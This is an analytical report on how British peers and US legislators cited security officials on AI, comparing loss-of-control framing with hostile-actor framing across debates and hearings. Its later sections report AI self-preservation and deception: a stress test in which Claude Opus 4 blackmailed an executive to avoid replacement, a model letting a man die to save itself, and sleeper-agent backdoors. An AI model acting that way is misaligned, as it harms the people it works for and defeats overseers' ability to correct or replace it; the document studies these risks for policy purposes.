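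The day after the written question, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons. Nobody mentioned MI5 or McCallum, though Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, talked at length about developers losing control of their systems. He cited scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

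Mohamed and Dr Spencer, who spoke for the Conservatives, both talked about hostile states without citing a security official. Mohamed described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Spencer said it was naive at best to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI, and he wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly.

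One MP, Shockat Adam, complained that security was displacing other concerns. He said that when the government changed AISI's name from "Safety" to "Security", it narrowed the institute's remit to cybercrime, biohacking and harms to national security. The transcript from Westminster Brief shows that he thought algorithmic bias, discrimination, human rights and freedom of expression had lost out, but he did not say that loss of control had.

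Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, obtained a debate in the Lords for 8 January 2026 and included McCallum's sentence in his question. This probably did more than anything else to spread the quotation. Researchers at the House of Lords Library wrote their briefing around the question, so they reproduced the passage on control, with its caveats, but left out the preceding sentences on terrorists, states and MI5's own software. Peers who knew the speech only from the briefing would not have known that McCallum had also talked about misuse of AI.

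The briefing also contains evidence that McCallum did not put loss of control on the government's agenda. Ministers had already commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control incident, and RAND had reported in July 2025. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that AI companies plan how to contain an incident, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

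### The debate of 8 January 2026

Thirteen people, including the minister, spoke in the debate. It lasted 52 minutes and took place in Grand Committee, where peers debate in a separate room without voting. The table below codes each speech as a whole, using the categories set out earlier and the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026). "Misalignment" marks speakers who described a system resisting its makers or discussed the problem of aligning AI with human aims.

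| Speaker | Cites MI5? | Hostile actor? | Loss of control? | Main request or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | Yes | No | Yes, with misalignment | Ban superintelligence in the UK and seek an international ban |
| Lord Colgrain (Conservative) | No | Yes | No | Stop criminal uses of AI; strengthen AISI without slowing growth |
| Baroness Kidron (crossbench) | No | No | Yes | British control over key AI systems; more power for AISI |
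| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes | Regulation, and a government plan for dealing with the risks |
| Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | No | No | Yes, with misalignment | Ban superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| Baroness Bennett (Green) | No | No | No | None; warns about fragile power and data supplies |
| Baroness Browning (Conservative) | No | No | No | A timetable for government action |
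| Baroness Cass (crossbench) | No | No | Yes, with misalignment | Legislation |
| Baroness Ritchie (Labour) | No | No | Yes, with misalignment | Legislation and ways to hold companies accountable |
| Baroness Harding (Conservative) | Yes | No | Yes | An ethical inquiry like the 1980s one on embryo research |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | No | Yes | Yes, with misalignment | Binding legislation; AI skills; lower energy use |
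| Viscount Camrose (Conservative) | Yes | No | Yes, with misalignment | An agreed definition of AGI; international standards |
| Lord Leong (Labour, minister) | Yes | No | Yes, with misalignment | AISI testing and alignment research; existing regulators |

Five of the thirteen speakers cited MI5, all in connection with loss of control, and none of them mentioned a hostile state using AI. Viscount Camrose did quote Vladimir Putin's line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he used it to explain why some countries and organisations put speed ahead of safety. In the whole debate, ten speakers raised loss of control and three raised hostile actors.

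Some of the coding is open to argument. Baroness Foster distinguished intentional harm, which she hoped would be fairly easy to regulate, from unintentional or reckless harm, and she cited McCallum on the unintentional kind. That category includes much harm unrelated to loss of control, such as harm from the unregulated AI teddy bears she mentioned next. But she had just called superintelligent AI the riskiest type, and she later said that even developers don't understand what they create, so "loss of control" seems the better reading. Baroness Bennett's "malevolent force" would attack the electricity and data that AI depends on, which is not misuse of AI. A second coder might well disagree about Baroness Cass, who warned of a "point of no return" without describing what would happen there.

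Baroness Kidron responded to the wording of Fairfax's question without naming the source of that wording. She said AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can step in soon enough, not because it suddenly became clever. Her explanation describes passive loss of control well. She worried most about British dependence on American suppliers, which one security expert had described to her as economic warfare.

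All five speakers who cited MI5 discussed loss of control, as did five of the eight who did not cite it. Hostile actors were raised by one speaker who cited MI5 and two who did not. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that citing MI5 leads peers to focus on adversaries, because there were few speeches, each only a few minutes long, and Fairfax had set the subject for everybody by asking how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable".

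For the same reason, the five citations are not five separate decisions to consult MI5. Fairfax chose the quotation, and anyone who then read the debate's title or the Library's briefing would have seen it. Camrose said he had found the Library's notes helpful. Lord Leong, as the minister replying, could hardly have ignored the quotation.

### How the warning changed

McCallum's warning sounded more urgent as peers repeated it. In his written question, Fairfax kept McCallum's description of the risks as "potential future" ones, but he left those two words out when he spoke, which made a possible danger sound more like a present one. He then cited the warning alongside those from AI scientists and company chiefs about human extinction, and argued that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. McCallum had taken care to distance himself from Hollywood, but Fairfax recommended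 the film *Ex Machina*, in which, he said, the AI "does not allow the plug to be pulled out".

Baroness Harding referred to "very real fears, expressed by the head of MI5 no less" that the technology could get out of control, though McCallum had expressed something closer to professional caution. Her "no less" is perhaps the clearest sign in the debate that the speech was cited because of who gave it. She used only the fact that it came from an unlikely person, to support her request for an ethical inquiry. This fits the idea that a security official's authority makes loss of control easier to raise, but it does not show that she would otherwise have kept quiet.

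The minister, Leong, softened the warning and presented it as support for what the government was already doing. He told peers that it was "focused on responsibility", not panic or science fiction, and that it showed advanced AI now mattered to national security, the economy and public safety. McCallum had not mentioned the economy in that passage.

A larger change came two weeks later. During questions in the Lords chamber on 22 January, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, said that McCallum had warned about harm from autonomous systems "free of human oversight". In the next sentence he cited the espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected, then asked how the government would maintain meaningful human control before it became impossible. Anthropic had disclosed that campaign in November, a month after McCallum spoke. The danger was also different, because people were directing the operation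 and the AI was doing what they wanted.

Russell's question therefore counts as a mixed passage, with both a hostile actor and a loss of control. But he did not say who the spies were or ask for measures to stop them. He used the case as evidence that AI could now act with little human input. In the exchange, on Parallel Parliament (2026), an example of state-backed hacking supported an argument about uncontrolled AI, which is roughly the reverse of the suspected effect. A peer who heard it might still wrongly conclude that McCallum had been talking about cyberattacks, and that better cyber defence would deal with his concern.

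On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted McCallum and AISI, which had warned that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He urged the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, said he was right to mention AISI's research and that the government took it very seriously. She did not mention MI5, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

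The version of this exchange in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shifts the speakers' names by one place, so Hunt's quotation appears under the minister's title. A program that counts citations using these labels would wrongly attribute the MI5 citation to the government, when Hunt had used it against the government.

That was the last of the nine citations. Three days later Hunt opened a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and quoted AISI's warning again, at greater length. Neither he nor any other speaker mentioned McCallum, although control was the main subject. Lord Strasburger explained misalignment and described how a system might seek power or resist being switched off. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, said control was the key issue, without citing any agency.

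Foster, who had cited McCallum on 8 January, now asked the government to recognise the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI "as a national security priority", this time without citing him. In the same speech she used the Chinese espionage case as an example of harm that had already begun, and called for international efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

The strongest hostile-actor argument of the month came from Lord Markham, a Conservative, who opposed a one-sided moratorium. He said superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, and he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about Western developers. He cited no intelligence assessment for this. He also took misalignment seriously, and wanted heavy investment in checking that models are aligned and finding out whether kill switches can work. In the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament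 (2026), he treats the threat from adversaries as a reason not to stop development, but he still seems to have worried about control.

When Baroness Berger asked her question about superintelligence on 3 February, she cited the head of the International Monetary Fund, who had said at Davos that AI was moving very fast and that nobody knew how to make it safe. Berger wanted independent testing of AI before and after release. Leong replied that AISI tested models against red lines including deception and the ability to copy themselves, and that the government would legislate "where necessary". Nobody mentioned MI5 in the exchange (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

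### What peers asked for and what ministers offered

McCallum had recommended no policy, so the peers' proposals came from elsewhere, and they went much further than his warning. Fairfax and Goldsmith wanted superintelligence banned, at least until people knew how to control it. Strasburger, Foster and the Bishop of Hereford supported a ban or moratorium in the later debate. Lord Tarassenko, however, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but saw no prospect of international talks while Donald Trump was president.

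Neither Leong nor Lloyd said whether the government favoured a ban, and Lloyd did not accept or reject a moratorium when answering a debate about one. Fairfax had also asked ministers to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, but Leong did not address this in reply.

More peers wanted legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and peers from several parties asked what had happened to that promise. Ministers replied that the law should mostly regulate AI at the point of use. Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the data protection regulator deals with AI that handles personal information. The company that built the underlying model is not subject to any AI-specific law. Leong added that he personally thought it would be very difficult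 to cover everything in one bill.

Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. The objection matters for loss of control because, if a model deceives its testers or copies itself out of a laboratory, the danger arises before any hospital or bank has used it, and it is not obvious which existing regulator would be responsible. Clement-Jones developed the point on 29 January, arguing that nobody could regulate, sector by sector, the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

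Harding's proposal was more modest but made no more progress. She wanted an inquiry modelled on the one Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's inquiry proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Harding said that AISI studies what models do, but that nobody was deciding what they ought to do. She asked again on 26 January, and Lloyd replied by describing AISI's research. Tarassenko supported the idea on 29 January. On 3 February he asked for an expert commission or working group, and Leong replied by telling him about AISI's tests.

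Ministers could point to some work on control. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping AI systems controllable. Lloyd said the institute shared its evidence with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. But Tarassenko pointed out that AISI tested models under voluntary agreements, and asked the government to consider a law compelling companies to open up their models.

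Much of the rest was about economic growth. Leong and Lloyd repeatedly mentioned a fund of about £500 million for British AI companies, along with new data centre zones and training for workers. The fund is more than thirty times the size of the alignment project, although that project is only part of what the government spends on AI safety. When Russell asked how people would stay in control of AI, Leong talked about the Moon landing, Henry Ford and investment. If anything displaced discussion of loss of control in these exchanges, it was the economy, since ministers hardly mentioned foreign enemies.

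### ControlAI's part

Other peers besides Fairfax had help from ControlAI. On 8 January Baroness Ritchie said the group's advisers had briefed her that no technical solution to the control problem was in sight. Hunt and Foster thanked the group on 29 January. ControlAI staff had watched the December Commons debate from the public gallery, although Mohamed thanked PauseAI for help.

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, ten months before McCallum's speech, with no contacts and about three people working on it. It held more than 160 meetings over the following sixteen months, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed its statement afterward. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and the rest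 from the devolved legislatures. It says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

The post credits ControlAI with spearheading two Lords debates on superintelligence, presumably those of 8 and 29 January. The post is not a neutral source, since its authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI, let the group comment on a draft, and recommend giving it more money. They disclose all this, and the peers' thanks support the claim that ControlAI was closely involved.

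The post may also help explain why ministers talked so much about growth. It counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. It acknowledges that such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence.

ControlAI's influence is easier to see in what the peers asked for than in the quotation. The Library's briefing describes the group as campaigning for a ban on developing superintelligence because of the danger of losing control of it, and Fairfax requested something close to that. However, he told the committee that he had spoken on the subject two years earlier, and once before that in his twenties. The most likely explanation is that he was already worried about AI, found McCallum's sentence useful or had it found for him by someone at ControlAI, and used it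 to introduce a policy McCallum had never mentioned.

It is less clear that ControlAI routinely supplied the quotation. Ritchie, who had a briefing from the group, did not mention MI5, and Harding, Camrose and Russell cited MI5 without mentioning ControlAI. If McCallum's words had been a standard part of the group's material, the moratorium debate would have been an obvious place to use them. Hunt and Foster had both cited him earlier that month, and both thanked ControlAI that afternoon, but neither mentioned him. Five days later, Berger, who according to Fortune was leading the group's campaign by July, also had the chance to cite McCallum but cited the head of the IMF instead.

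## The 2026 US threat assessment in Congress

On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that humans must stay in control of machines that may "threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This was blunter than anything McCallum had said. Thirteen senators then questioned her and the four agency heads beside her, but none mentioned this warning or asked about Chinese AI. The United States had been at war with Iran for nearly three weeks, and the senators mostly wanted to talk about that.

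### What the agencies wrote about AI

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its 34-page Annual Threat Assessment the same day. AI has its own section of about 370 words, next to one on quantum computing.

Six of the section's fifteen sentences are about competition between countries. The agencies call China the "most capable competitor" and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. They credit China with a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships. They also write that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but that other countries' progress is challenging that advantage. They add that China and the United States both want to be able to make advanced chips at home.

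The military passage describes what AI can do without naming an enemy. According to the agencies, AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. They expect it could also help design weapons, affect cyber attack and defence, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The passage also covers the agencies' own use of AI to interpret very large datasets.

The agencies address human control in two sentences. Near the start of the section, they call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". At the end of the military passage, they write that such applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Because the passage includes intelligence analysis, this warning seems to apply to American systems as well as foreign ones.

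These two sentences differ from most of the assessment, in which the agencies estimate how likely things are. For example, they write that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, and that China "probably" will keep trying to unify with Taiwan without a war. The agencies don't estimate how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, or describe how it might happen. A legislator could quote the two sentences as a statement of principle, but they contain no finding that would help win an argument about whether the risk is real.

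The AI section also has less hostile-actor framing than one might expect from spy agencies, because a country can overtake America in AI without misusing it. A strict coder would mark most of the section as about neither hostile actors nor loss of control. The cyber threat section, which covers criminal groups and hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, does not mention AI.

### Changes since 2024

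Earlier editions contained more about misuse, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the agencies said AI could help develop new chemical weapons. They also expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics living abroad, and authoritarian regimes to use AI for fake content and mass surveillance. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes but were more concerned about Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. They also described China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

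The 2026 assessment gives AI much more prominence and still discusses the rivalry with China, but it has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference. Officials discussed both at the 2024 hearing. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine, and a State Department official warned that generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections.

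Between 2024 and 2026, the written assessment lost much of its material on hostile actors and AI. The sentences about human control may have been added. Defense One mentions a warning about AI autonomy only for 2026, which suggests but does not prove that the warning was new.

Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that this was the first assessment since 2017 with nothing on foreign attempts to influence American elections. He concluded that the agencies were no longer free to speak honestly about the subject. Gabbard replied that the assessment matched the President's priorities and that the agencies were still watching for such threats. Domestic politics probably explains the omission better than any change in the threat, since Republicans and the Trump administration had spent two years dismantling government and university programmes against misinformation.

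### Gabbard's two statements

Gabbard spent about a minute and a half of her 22-minute opening statement on AI. She first raised it while discussing hackers, saying it would "likely accelerate" the threats they pose, though she added that defenders were using the same tools. She gave the example of the August 2025 extortion campaign here, which connected AI with cybercrime in a way that the written section on cyber threats had not.

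Gabbard attributed the campaign only to "cyber actors". Defense One's report of the hearing described it as "China-run", but the reference to China came from the journalist. A legislator who relied on the news report could easily have cited Gabbard as blaming a hostile state when she had not.

Later in the statement she discussed China's strength in AI, then human control, then the battlefield. The phrase about machines violating Americans' interests does not appear in the written assessment, where the agencies refer more drily to control of "the machines". In her version the machine causes the harm with no enemy behind it, so the sentence counts as talk of loss of control. It is less clear whether she meant misalignment, because she could have been thinking of a drone that picks the wrong target or of an AI agent with aims of its own.

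When Gabbard addressed the House committee the next day, she put human control first and China second, and added China's 2030 goal, which she had left out in the Senate. The change in order is probably just editing, and is less telling than a distinction she made in both statements. She introduced the judgement about China's strength with "The IC assesses", meaning it was the intelligence community's formal view, but she did not use those words for human control, which she presented as good advice.

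### What senators asked

Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), a commercial transcript of the open session, covers 143 minutes. AI came up four times, including in Gabbard's opening statement:

| Speaker | Time on AI | Subject | Hostile actor? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbard, in her opening statement | About 1½ minutes | Hackers, China, the battlefield, human control | Yes | Yes |
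| John Ratcliffe, CIA director, answering Tom Cotton | One sentence | A 45% rise in CIA intelligence collection on technology and AI | No | No |
| Ron Wyden (Democrat) | One sentence | AI searches of location data that the government buys | No | No |
| James Lankford (Republican) and Kash Patel, FBI director | About 3½ minutes | Online scams against American families | Yes | No |

Together these come to about five minutes, or 3.5% of the hearing. This is a generous count because it includes the whole exchange about scams, and Patel mentioned AI only once in his reply.

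Lankford gave the hearing's clearest citation of a security agency on AI. He said that AI was making international scams much worse, cited an FBI figure of almost $17 billion for losses to scammers in 2024, and added that "the Worldwide Threats has mentioned this". The written assessment mentions financial fraud by criminal organisations but does not connect it to AI. Gabbard's extortion example was closer to his point, but Lankford had come from another hearing, so he may not have heard it.

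Patel answered that the FBI had moved analysts out of Washington and was working with governments in Southeast Asia to shut down the compounds where many of the scammers work. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party was backing those compounds. Lankford had mentioned only scammers, so here a security official did shift the discussion from criminals to a hostile state. But criminals and hostile states are both hostile actors, and Patel did not divert attention from loss of control, because nobody had been discussing it.

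Wyden used an FBI director's words for a very different purpose, to argue for a bill called the Government Surveillance Reform Act. He reminded Patel that the previous director had testified in 2023 that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Patel said the bureau did buy commercially available information and found it valuable. Wyden called buying such data without a warrant an "outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment", which limits government searches, and said AI made the practice particularly dangerous because it could comb through so much private information. This counts as a citation because Wyden used Patel's answer as evidence, but the danger he described came from the security agencies themselves.

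At the hearing, legislators cited officials on AI twice, once about criminals and once about government surveillance. That is far too few citations to test whether citing officials changes what legislators say.

### How the war crowded out AI

Eleven of the thirteen senators asked about Iran, the war or its effects. Democrats asked whether the agencies had warned the President that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Republicans asked Ratcliffe to confirm that Iran had been a threat. Thirteen American service members had died, and the head of the National Counterterrorism Center had resigned the day before the hearing, saying Iran posed no imminent danger. Senators spent much of the remaining time on terrorism, surveillance law and Gabbard's presence at an FBI search of an election office in Georgia.

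The hearing's rules made the competition for time worse. Cotton, the committee's chairman, allowed one round of questions with seven minutes for each senator, so any time a senator spent on runaway AI left less time to ask about a war. He also said this was the committee's only public hearing of the year with these officials.

Unfamiliarity with the subject does not explain the silence. Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, three of the four senators behind the 2024 framework on extreme AI risks, all asked questions. Reed asked about Iran and Russia, Moran about weapons for Ukraine and the war's effect on Russian oil revenue, and King about Iran and climate migration. (Rev's transcript puts Reed's questions under Mike Rounds's name, so a search for Reed's remarks would miss them.)

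The war drew senators' attention away from hostile actors' use of AI just as much as from uncontrolled machines. Susan Collins asked about Chinese hacking of American telephone networks and infrastructure without mentioning AI. Mark Kelly got Gabbard and Ratcliffe to agree that China and Russia were America's main rivals, then turned to the war's effect on oil revenues. Iran dominated the hearing, but the senators were worried about its missiles, its nuclear programme and its hold on the strait.

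This fits a looser version of the suspicion about security talk, that when legislators discuss AI in a setting devoted to enemies, discussion of the current enemy may take up all the time. It doesn't show that quoting security officials makes people talk about AI as a weapon, because there was hardly any talk about AI.

Gabbard's sentence may have come up out of public view. The committee went into a closed session half an hour later, and senators had two more days to submit written questions.

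The contrast with the House of Lords suggests that an official's words need someone to take them up. Gabbard's sentence was about 35 words long, much shorter than McCallum's passage on control, and came between the Arctic and quantum computing in a survey of global threats. No senator took it up as Lord Fairfax had taken up McCallum's warning. Nothing in the hearing indicated that campaigners had noticed it.

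### The House hearing and later citations

The House committee focused on much the same subjects on 19 March. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, devoted his opening statement to Iran, surveillance powers, foreign spies and the unexplained illnesses known as Havana syndrome. The prepared text, published as the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing* (2026), does not mention AI, even where he lists cyber attacks on private-sector innovators. Members had five minutes each. *Gottheimer Questions Intelligence Leaders at Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026), a press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, lists his subjects as Iran, risks to the global economy, domestic terrorism and antisemitism. The Daily Signal also reported that he asked whether Israel had forced President Trump to act against Iran. These accounts cover too few members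 to show how much of the House hearing concerned AI.

Examples of members citing the assessment on AI in the following months are hard to find. The House intelligence committee returned to AI on 21 July, at a hearing on new threats 25 years after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials argued at the hearing that the intelligence agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting American AI companies from foreign espionage.

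The witnesses used hostile-actor framing, but their testimony does not count as a citation of a security official because they were not legislators and had left government.

The testimony also shows how the two framings can lead people to see the same company in opposite ways. Someone worried about espionage sees an AI laboratory as a potential victim that the government should protect, while someone worried about loss of control sees it as the place where the danger is most likely to begin and thinks the government should inspect it. A committee could support both protection and inspection, but members who hear only about espionage have little reason to ask what the laboratory itself is doing.

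An intelligence chief spoke to legislators about AI again at the November hearing on the technology failures, where Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, ruled out an orchestrated foreign attack.

### Whether the agencies' remit explains the framing

The intelligence agencies exist mainly to study foreigners, which affects how they write about AI. Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021, the law behind the Annual Threat Assessment, requires a report on worldwide threats to national security. About half of the 2026 edition is organised by region, with overviews of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This structure has an obvious place for a threat from one of those countries, but not for a misaligned model in a Californian data centre.

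When Moran asked about American weapons supplies, Lieutenant General James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said his agency looks at "the foreign threat" and somewhat less at "friendly capabilities". He was talking about munitions, but the distinction seems to apply to AI too, because American companies make many of the most capable models and an intelligence officer would see these as friendly capabilities.

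Politicians from both parties want the agencies to keep to this boundary. Warner criticized Gabbard for attending the search in Georgia, since the warrant showed no foreign connection. Crawford, a Republican, told her the next day that the intelligence community must stay out of domestic policy debates. An official assessment that an American company was losing control of its model might well look like intervening in such a debate, especially while Congress was arguing about how to regulate AI.

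Readers interested in national security may also prefer assessments that focus on adversaries. A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment a "strong grade" for its analysis of cyber threats and its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticised the agencies for hedging about specific cyber operations by adversaries.

But the remit is looser than this suggests. In 2026 the agencies wrote about several threats that have no enemy behind them, including Ebola, mpox and extreme weather that drives people to migrate. They also warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to the "unintentional release of pathogens". This closely parallels loss of control, since in both cases a technology causes harm that nobody intended. If the assessment can include an accident in a biology laboratory, it could also include one in an AI laboratory.

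The assessment's yearly cycle does not prevent it from covering loss of control either. The 2026 edition used information available up to 14 March, so it could not cover the AI incidents of that summer. The agencies say they focus on the coming year, but they also forecast how many missiles could threaten the United States in 2035. Since they look nine years ahead on other subjects, uncertainty about when AI might escape control is no reason to leave it out.

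The law also cannot explain why the contents changed, because the same statute applied in 2024, when the agencies discussed AI and disinformation, and in 2026, when they dropped the subject. King asked why they had also dropped climate change. Gabbard said the assessment focused on the President's priorities and on matters where the government could take "operational action" to protect American interests.

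Her second criterion may be more useful for understanding how the agencies treat AI. They can spy on a Chinese laboratory, warn a company about hackers or help break up a criminal network. It is much less clear what operation they could mount against a misaligned American model, and the assessment does not suggest one. This could be why the assessment gives dates and details for China's ambitions but describes human control as something everybody ought to ensure.

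The agencies' remit and the President's priorities together explain fairly well why the written assessment emphasizes China, but they don't explain why the senators were silent about uncontrolled machines. Gabbard had plainly raised the subject before the committee, and the senators could ask her about anything they liked, but they chose to ask about Iran.

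## How Congress's debate on China treats loss of control

If hostile-actor framing pushes out talk of loss of control, the effect should be clearest when Congress debates China. In June 2025 the House committee on rivalry with China held a hearing on AI. Four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. No senator did so at the intelligence hearing nine months later. But some of the House exchanges that began with a fault in an American model turned to Chinese AI.

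### The senators' framework of 2024

The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King began as a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group on 16 April 2024. In *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from the Office of Senator Angus King, the senators called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from future AI models. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and proposed that the federal government oversee the hardware behind frontier models and the models' development and deployment.

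The senators' list of risks did not include loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, pointed this out the next month. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) otherwise welcomed the framework, but asked the senators to go beyond misuse and address the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

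The omission might have mattered less in practice than on paper, because an official checking whether an unreleased model could help design a pathogen would have had access to the same model and company as one checking whether it deceived its testers. But the list of threats would have given the official no instruction to check for deception.

The framework never became law. The four senators and Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill in December 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January, and Romney retired at the same time. The senators named it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, perhaps because they expected a bill about dominance to attract more support than one about preventing catastrophes.

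### A hearing on the AI arms race

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025. The advance notice, House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), said it would be about "the AI Arms Race". The official transcript, House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), gives its full title as "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. He wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips.

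All three witnesses worked outside government. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Mark Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and was by then head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and is its head of policy.

No member quoted a serving security official to support a point about AI. Representative Jill Tokuda mentioned the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal cyber-defence agency, but only to object to cuts in its budget. The hearing is therefore evidence of how a debate on China affects discussion of loss of control, but not of the effect of citing security officials.

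Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and one towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure loss-of-control risk and "weaponization risk". If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards, with ways to verify compliance.

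Beall soon blurred the distinction between his two races. He said that any nation developing superintelligence could cause a crisis, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC", and warned of wrecked electricity grids and emptied bank accounts if such systems fell into the wrong hands. He later thanked Representative Ashley Hinson for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse".

Clark distinguished misuse from accidents, in which AI does things its creators did not intend. His example of an accident was a stress test much like the one the House of Lords Library described. In the test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, working at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, though nobody had seen this behavior in the real world.

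The table lists everyone who raised loss of control and shows whether they treated it as a reason to outpace China, negotiate or act at home.

| Speaker | Danger described | Outpace China? | Negotiate? | Rules or tests at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | A "rogue AI army"; a model that lets a man die to save itself | Yes | No | Yes, a law requiring alignment |
| Mark Beall (witness) | People lose control of superintelligence | Partly | Yes, narrowly | Yes, classified tests |
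| Jack Clark (witness) | A model blackmails an executive | Yes, with export controls | No | Yes, federal tests |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | His own computer turns on him | No | No | No |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | A state loses control and an independent AI emerges | No | No | Yes, oversight in general terms |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI does its own research in ways people can't control | Yes | No | Perhaps; he agreed with Beall about a red line |

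A defence or security background did not reliably predict what people said. Beall, who had worked at the Pentagon, raised loss of control himself. Mahnken, whose first job in defence was on export controls, worried most that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong. Representative Zach Nunn, who said he had been a counterintelligence officer, spoke about Huawei, a Chinese AI company called Zhipu, and software that could write 10,000 battle plans in under a minute.

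Mahnken described one danger close to passive loss of control. He said that Chinese commanders tend to see war as a science with correct answers and might "let the algorithms do the deciding". They could then start a war because they wrongly believed AI would win it for them. He presented this as a weakness of authoritarian armies. Nunn replied that Americans also needed to be realistic about what AI could do for them.

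### What members did with the danger

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from the film *The Matrix* in which people fight machines that have "broken loose from human control". He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It isn't clear whether he meant that China or the AI would do this. He went on to say that nobody should release either an American or a Chinese system until it was known to be safe.

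He and Moolenaar introduced a bill that day to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. He was still working on a second bill, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values.

The exchange between Dunn and Clark is the clearest example of a worry about misalignment becoming a worry about China. Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter and, without mentioning China, asked whether he should worry that his computer might use his banking data against him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. He added that people would not hear about it if it happened in Chinese models, "which is where severe risks could come from".

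Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark described "sleeper agents", models trained to act normally until a particular word or phrase triggers different behavior, such as writing insecure code. He thought an Anthropic team would need a month to check a single model for this, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

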